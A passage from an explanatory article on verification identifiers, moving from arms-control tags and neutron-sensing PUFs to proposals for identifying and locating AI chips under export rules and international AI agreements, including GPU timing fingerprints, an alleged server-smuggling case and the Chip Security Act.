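Each side has reason to fear the other's equipment. The Host worries that the Inspector's instrument might endanger a warhead, measure more than the treaty allows, or transmit secrets. If the Host supplies the instrument, the Inspector worries that it will show whatever the Host wants. A joint examination might miss a hidden circuit, and the sealed cases that protect an instrument from tampering also keep the other side from checking what it does.

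The Buddy Tag relies heavily on trusted electronics. The Inspector supplies it and the Host keeps it for years, so a Host that got into the case unnoticed could make the light stay green. Sandia built a metal case with a small window. Inspectors could scan the case for repaired holes using eddy currents, which are electric currents induced in the metal. To address the Host's fears, the design has no radio link. Sabina Jordan, the lead engineer of the original Buddy Tag, suggested leaving the tags off between inspections so that they couldn't record the warheads' movements.

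A PUF cover needs no battery or permanently stored key, but the Inspector still has to trust the chip inside that measures the cover and uses the resulting key. The radio-wave room requires less trust. After the Inspector finishes enrolment, the Host can run the transmitter, the motors and the computer, because a rigged instrument would still have to produce the right responses. But the Host has to accept the Inspector's radio equipment near its warheads during enrolment.

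*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes a sensor with no electronics. It is a small glass vial of clear gel containing microscopic spheres and droplets of a superheated liquid, which is above its boiling point but has not yet boiled. A sufficiently energetic neutron makes a droplet expand into a bubble about 0.6 millimetres wide, which permanently pushes the nearby spheres out of place. The vial is an optical PUF like Pappu's token, so the bubble changes its speckle pattern. In the cloudier gels, between one and nine bubbles were enough to make the pattern unrelated to the original.

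The Inspector records some of the patterns in private, then brings the vials to the Host, which can take a few apart to check for hidden devices. To test whether a container holds uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the parties place it between the vials and a source whose neutrons have too little energy to trigger the droplets. If either material is present, these neutrons split some of its atoms, which release neutrons energetic enough to form bubbles. The Host then shines its own laser through the vials and reports the patterns. If they match the Inspector's records, no bubbles formed and the container held neither material.

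The Host could try a relay by exposing dummy vials and keeping the enrolled ones in another room for the laser test. To prevent this, the parties remove the vials after the exposure and shuffle them before the test.

This method could confirm that a supposedly empty container is empty, because the Host can't fake an unchanged pattern. But the Host could produce a changed one by damaging the vial or exposing it to another neutron source, so the method is much less able to prove that a container holds a warhead and wouldn't reliably expose the mock-ups that the Buddy Tag misses. The gel also limits how long a vial can be used. In an earlier study of a similar gel without the spheres, bubbles stayed in place with no visible change for the first two months, which is long enough for an inspection but far too short for an identifier that has to last as long as a treaty.

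## Proposals to identify AI chips, 2024 to 2026

A US indictment from March 2026 describes an alleged fraud involving a very simple applied tag, the serial-number sticker. The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and servers that contain them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an American manufacturer sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 to a company in Southeast Asia that claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors allege that this company had a shipping firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China without a licence. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

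### Thousands of dummy servers

When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. Some of the dummies from an August 2025 audit reappeared when the Department of Commerce, which enforces the export rules, came to inspect. Before that inspection, one of the defendants and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them doing this.

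That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, and that the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. The company is not a defendant. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court. No trial has yet tested the prosecutors' account of the stickers.

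If that account is right, the smugglers expected inspectors to accept an inventory tag as proof of identity. A sticker that tore or changed colour when heated, like the tags Fetter and Garwin wanted, would have made the transfer harder, but anyone with a label printer can make a second sticker with the same number.

The replicas didn't work, so switching one on would have exposed it, and no unclonable identifier was needed. A smuggler who expected that test could fill the warehouse with working servers with older chips, and alter their software to report the right model and serial numbers. To rule this out, the Inspector needs an identifier that comes from the AI chip itself and that other hardware can't imitate.

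### What an AI agreement would need

Several researchers have proposed ways for countries such as the United States and China to check each other's compliance with limits on AI development. Training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, so most of these plans begin with locating the chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to check where AI chips are. In the simpler one, each country lists its data centres and chips in a registry, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is there. In the other, each chip proves its identity and location remotely. For identity, they suggest either a PUF or a private cryptographic key stored on the chip. They reject basic serial numbers as too easy to defeat.

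They also rate how feasible each measure is and estimate how long it would take to design and put into use.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip identity from a key or PUF | High | 1–3 years |
| Secure cryptographic operations on the chip | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Location from timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
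| Chips that show tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Chips that tampering destroys | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Medium | 2–5 years |

The last measure, FlexHEG for short, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone breaks in.

A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They call the assumptions behind the ratings very optimistic and have low confidence in most of them. The estimates also assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government has yet made that kind of effort, so "one to three years" is not a forecast that reliable chip identity would arrive by November 2027.

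The "high" rating for chip identity looks generous next to the others. Scher and Thiergart chose it partly because many AI chips already have some form of identity, but they add that nobody knows how well these versions would hold up against an adversary. They judge existing chips "likely insecure" against the most capable states and expect better ones to take at least two years to develop. The key's safety depends on the chip that holds it. Chips that are destroyed by tampering would protect the key, but they are rated only "medium" and may take five years.

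They also treat PUFs as a single technology and refer readers to Wikipedia for an explanation. But different types have different weaknesses. SRAM PUFs are vulnerable to key extraction, and arbiter PUFs to modelling attacks. The estimate of one to three years doesn't account for either problem, and is best read as the time needed to fit chips with an identifier that nobody has yet seriously tried to defeat.

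### Registries, inspections and small samples

The registry needs little new technology, but without good identifiers a Host could show inspectors the same chips at two data centres in turn, like the missiles in Fetter and Garwin's example. Scher and Thiergart propose security cameras and guarded perimeters at every declared site to keep the chips from being moved. They note that nuclear treaties have used continuous monitoring of this kind, though it requires the Host to accept a permanent foreign presence.

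Reliable identifiers would allow much lighter inspections. If a Host replaced 5,000 of 100,000 chips with imitations, an Inspector who tested 59 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one imitation. If the Host replaced only 500, the Inspector would need to test about 600 chips for the same chance. A team on site could manage either number. These figures assume that the Inspector chooses the chips and that the test always detects an imitation.

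The number of chips that can go missing without much harm depends on the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so losing track of a few dozen would do little harm. Scher and Thiergart are more concerned about small losses. They warn that groups of about 5,000 chips at different sites could train a large model together over a network, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too.

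### What the proposals assume about the Host

Both proposals assume the Host is a capable state. Scher and Thiergart assume it has physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. They want measures that make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, but they don't require perfect security. Baker and colleagues likewise require checks that work against states determined to hide violations.

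Baker and colleagues respond to this threat with six independent "layers" of checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Some layers depend much less than others on knowing which chip is which. A power meter, for example, can help estimate how much computing a data centre does, regardless of the serial numbers on its chips. But the Inspector also has to confirm that no large group of chips is running undeclared, and a meter at a declared site can't detect chips at an undeclared one.

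Baker and colleagues list much work to finish before the technical layers can be used. This includes designing tamper-proof enclosures for servers and developing openly vetted designs for the chips' security features. Today's chips may also prove too insecure and need replacing. The researchers expect that a Host could probably get around the technical layers until this work has made substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart's ratings suggest a less cautious view, although the two proposals agree on most of the underlying problems.

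### Replacing the key with a race

A chip can show roughly where it is by quickly answering a query from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay the server measures sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. Servers in several countries can narrow the location further. The method works only if the answer comes from the right chip. Nvidia's recent AI chips sign their answers with a stored key, so a Host that extracts the key can leave a cheap decoy with the key at the approved site and move the real chip.

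Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose replacing the key with an intrinsic identifier. These AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain many small processors working in parallel. Slight manufacturing differences affect how quickly each processor reaches the chip's shared memory. Hohentanner and colleagues showed in 2025 that software can detect these differences, and presented this as a threat to web users' privacy.

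The program keeps a counter in the shared memory. One thread (a sequence of instructions) on each processor tries to read the counter and add 1 to it. The chip lets only one thread do this at a time, so the number each thread reads shows the order in which it reached the counter.

Suppose a chip has three processors, and the counter starts at 0.

| | A reads | B reads | C reads |
|---|---|---|---|
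| Chip 1 at enrolment (order B, A, C) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chip 2 (order A, B, C) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chip 1 at a later check (order B, C, A) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The Inspector compares two readings by adding up the absolute differences between them. Chip 2 differs from the enrolled reading of chip 1 by 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The later reading of chip 1 also differs from the enrolled one by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, because A and C happened to finish in a different order. So a single round isn't enough to tell a different chip from ordinary noise. Tee and Happel run many rounds and join the results into one long fingerprint, in which lasting differences between chips add up while random ones partly cancel. They also warm the chip up first and resynchronize the processors at regular intervals.

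If the race were always the same, the Host could save one answer and replay it. The server therefore sends a seed, a number the program uses to calculate which thread runs on each processor and how long that thread waits before starting. A different seed produces a different race and a different fingerprint, so the seed serves as a challenge and the chip works something like a strong PUF. Tee and Happel compared fingerprints from 8 chips and 16 seeds, and found that those from different seeds were clearly distinct.

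The method resembles the arbiter PUF, but it is only a program, so it needs no new circuit, factory change or measuring instrument and could run on chips already in use.

### From 24 chips to 100,000

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, which gave 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of each set of ten runs served as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks. A check succeeded if the closest enrolled fingerprint made with the same seed came from the same chip.

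A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Because some runs were unusually noisy, the researchers also tried using the better match from two runs, which identified the right chip every time.

A perfect score in a small test still leaves room for error. Tee and Happel calculate that the true accuracy of paired runs could be as low as 98.5%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The figure fits a sample of 240 pairs: if each pair had a 98.5% chance of success, all 240 would succeed only about 2.7% of the time. An error rate of 1.5% among 100,000 chips would mean

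100,000 × 0.015 = 1,500

wrong identifications in every round of checks, or 78,000 a year if the Inspector checked each chip weekly. Under the limit of one in a million that the START planners set for their tag, the Inspector would expect one error in every ten rounds.

The Inspector could repeat any check that failed. If errors were independent, about 22 chips would fail twice in a row, and nearly all of those would pass a third check. But if a chip fails because its fingerprint has drifted, it will keep failing. The confidence interval is also calculated as if the 240 pairs were independent, although they all come from 24 chips. If one chip in ten had an unstable fingerprint, a sample of 24 would include no such chip about 8% of the time.

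Matching fingerprints would also be harder with more chips. The test had to distinguish each H200 from only 23 others. With 99,999 others, it is much more likely that one has a similar fingerprint by chance, and Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip to maintain accuracy.

In practice, the Inspector usually knows which chip should be replying and needs to compare the reply only with that chip's record. The number of other enrolled chips then doesn't matter, but the Inspector has to set a threshold, as with the reflective particle tag. The closest-match rule doesn't work here because it always picks an enrolled chip, even if the reply comes from a chip that was never enrolled. Tee and Happel plot the distances between fingerprints and find good separation between chips, but they don't give false acceptance and false rejection rates at any threshold, which would be more useful than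 the headline accuracy.

### How much distance a faster answer can hide

The reply time includes both the race and the journey. If the server receives the answer after a time T, and the race takes a time C, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × (T − C)/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that arrives 10 milliseconds later than the race alone would take puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

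The weak point is C, because the Inspector has to assume that the Host cannot run the race faster than expected. Tee and Happel warn that the Host might optimise the program or overclock the chip (run it above its normal speed). A 1% speedup on a 2.9-second run saves 29 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the Host could then move the chip about 2,900 kilometres farther away, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong, without changing the total delay.

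To keep this hidden distance below 100 kilometres, the Inspector would have to be sure that the Host could not save even 1 millisecond, or about 0.03% of the run. Natural variation in the run time would cause the same difficulty, and Tee and Happel don't report how large it is. A shorter run would help, since a Host that saved 1% of a tenth of a second would gain only 1 millisecond, but it would leave fewer rounds for telling chips apart.

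A relay faces the same limit, because it returns the correct fingerprint and only the delay can reveal it.

### Ageing, heat and imitation

Tee and Happel don't yet know whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same over its working life, or even after being switched off and on or shipped to a customer. They also have to test it at different temperatures. If heat changes the result, they suggest correcting for the change or enrolling each chip under several conditions, much as Rührmair proposed recording a PUF's responses at several temperatures. An AI chip that has run at full load for years may differ considerably from a new one, just as memory cells change after holding the same data for a long time.

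It is even less clear whether a Host could imitate the fingerprint. The protocol is secure only if nobody can calculate the right answer in time without the chip, even after studying the program and seeing how other chips respond to the same seed. The code is public, and at 2.9 seconds a run, a Host could collect nearly 11 million fingerprints a year from one chip it owns. For comparison, programs needed only a few hundred response bits to predict a simple arbiter PUF.

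A GPU is much more complicated than an arbiter, and no equally simple formula for its races is publicly known. That offers limited reassurance, because Tee and Happel found their program by trial and improvement and don't fully understand why it works. Nvidia's engineers may know much more about the chip's internal delays. A Host might also avoid a full simulation by running the race on another H200 and trying to correct the result for the known differences between the two chips. Nobody has published an attempt to do this.

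Tee and Happel want other teams to attack the method repeatedly. They also suggest writing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a Host that had learned to imitate all the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one. This is a software version of the hidden features that Fetter and Garwin proposed for tags, and it has similar drawbacks. The Inspector would have to run the reserve programs at enrolment too, to get reference answers for later comparison. The Host would later have to run unfamiliar code on machines that may hold its most valuable AI models, and would probably want to examine that code first.

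### The chip, the board or the server

An AI server typically contains eight GPUs on a shared board. The serial number on the case identifies only the case, so a Host could send the board abroad and leave the numbered case in place. A number on the board has the same weakness, since a skilled workshop can remove a GPU from its board. An agreement that limits computing power needs to identify the chips themselves, for the same reason that Fetter and Garwin preferred to tag a tank's turret rather than its fender.

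Tags can also go on the chip's package, which an inspector can see and touch. In 2024, researchers at Purdue University proposed using random patterns of gold nanoparticles for this purpose. As with a reflective particle tag, an inspector can photograph the pattern with a trusted instrument. But someone has to take the server apart to reach the tag, and often remove the heatsink on top of the chip, so inspectors can't check it from abroad. The tag also identifies the package rather than the silicon inside, so its value depends on how hard it is to open the package and swap the silicon without disturbing the pattern.

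The racing fingerprint comes from the processors that do the restricted work, so the Host can't move the chip without it. In a FlexHEG, the key or PUF may instead be in the secure processor beside the AI chip. A correct answer then identifies the secure processor, not the AI chip, and only the enclosure ensures that the two are still together.

Enclosing a whole server would tie all eight chips to one identifier. But chips and other components fail, and each repair would break the seal, so an Inspector would have to attend the repair or enrol the server again. Enclosing each chip separately would allow ordinary repairs to the rest of the server, but it would require up to eight times as many enclosures, each with its own cooling problem.

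### Who enrols a chip

Tee and Happel want to record the fingerprints before the chips are sold and the Host has a chance to interfere. That is practical for new chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could watch production and follow each chip to its data centre.

Enrolling a chip would take considerable but manageable work. Eight runs with one seed take about 23 seconds. A weekly check for five years uses up 260 seeds, so enrollment would take about 1.7 hours. Daily checks would raise that to nearly 12 hours and hourly checks to nearly 12 days, a delay that a manufacturer able to sell every chip it makes would be reluctant to accept. If the fingerprint changes with temperature, the time multiplies again.

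Someone also has to keep the records secret, because a Host that knows the seeds in advance can prepare the answers before it moves the chip. The seller is the obvious party to do this, but its registry would need protection from its own staff. The US indictment accuses a co-founder of the server manufacturer. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over forged export documents for AI servers, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

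Chips already in use are a larger problem. Millions of AI chips existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of their locations. They estimated that inspectors could have a FlexHEG ready in one to two years and would need about another year to mass-produce it and add it to existing chips. But the inspectors would first have to find the chips, through declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers. The alternative is to wait for new chips to replace the old ones, which would take more than a year once production began.

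A late enrolment also proves less. If the Inspector records a chip's fingerprint in the Host's data centre, later checks can establish that the same chip is still there, but not how many others the Host failed to present. To find that out, the Inspector must compare the number enrolled with sales and production records. A Host that has had a chip for years may also have studied it, and the program's output could be passing through altered system software from the first day.

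When the Host manufactures its own chips, the Inspector can't rely on a foreign seller's records and has to consider a malicious PUF that only appears random. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the most severe difficulties for security features inside chips. Their research list includes a way to scan a finished chip and check whether its layout matches the agreed design. A fingerprint based on racing processors would be harder to fake with a small hidden circuit, because the race involves the whole chip. But a manufacturer could still build in a way to save and replay another chip's timing, and it would know the internal delays better than anyone.

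### What American law would require

Existing rules require a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would also require checks on where exported chips end up. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement.

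In the autumn of 2026, the bill was still pending and was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence act. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for bills that would restrict chip sales to China and that committee members wanted in the act.

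The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia had already announced a tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

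The two positions are compatible if they refer to different opponents. Getting a chip to report its location takes modest software work when the owner cooperates. But if the owner is a smuggler, or a state with a laboratory, a trustworthy report requires an identifier that the owner can't copy or relay.

The bill leaves open how strong the identifier has to be. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. This wording would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner.

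The techniques must also be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. This requirement favours keys that chips already contain over a fingerprinting method that researchers have tested on 24 chips.

The department could choose an electronic mechanism, such as timed signals, but periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would also count. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a customer could prepare for each visit. The alleged staging of dummy servers supports this objection, since Sun and the broker would have needed advance warning to prepare the warehouse. An audit that relied on serial-number stickers could qualify if the department considered it reliable enough.
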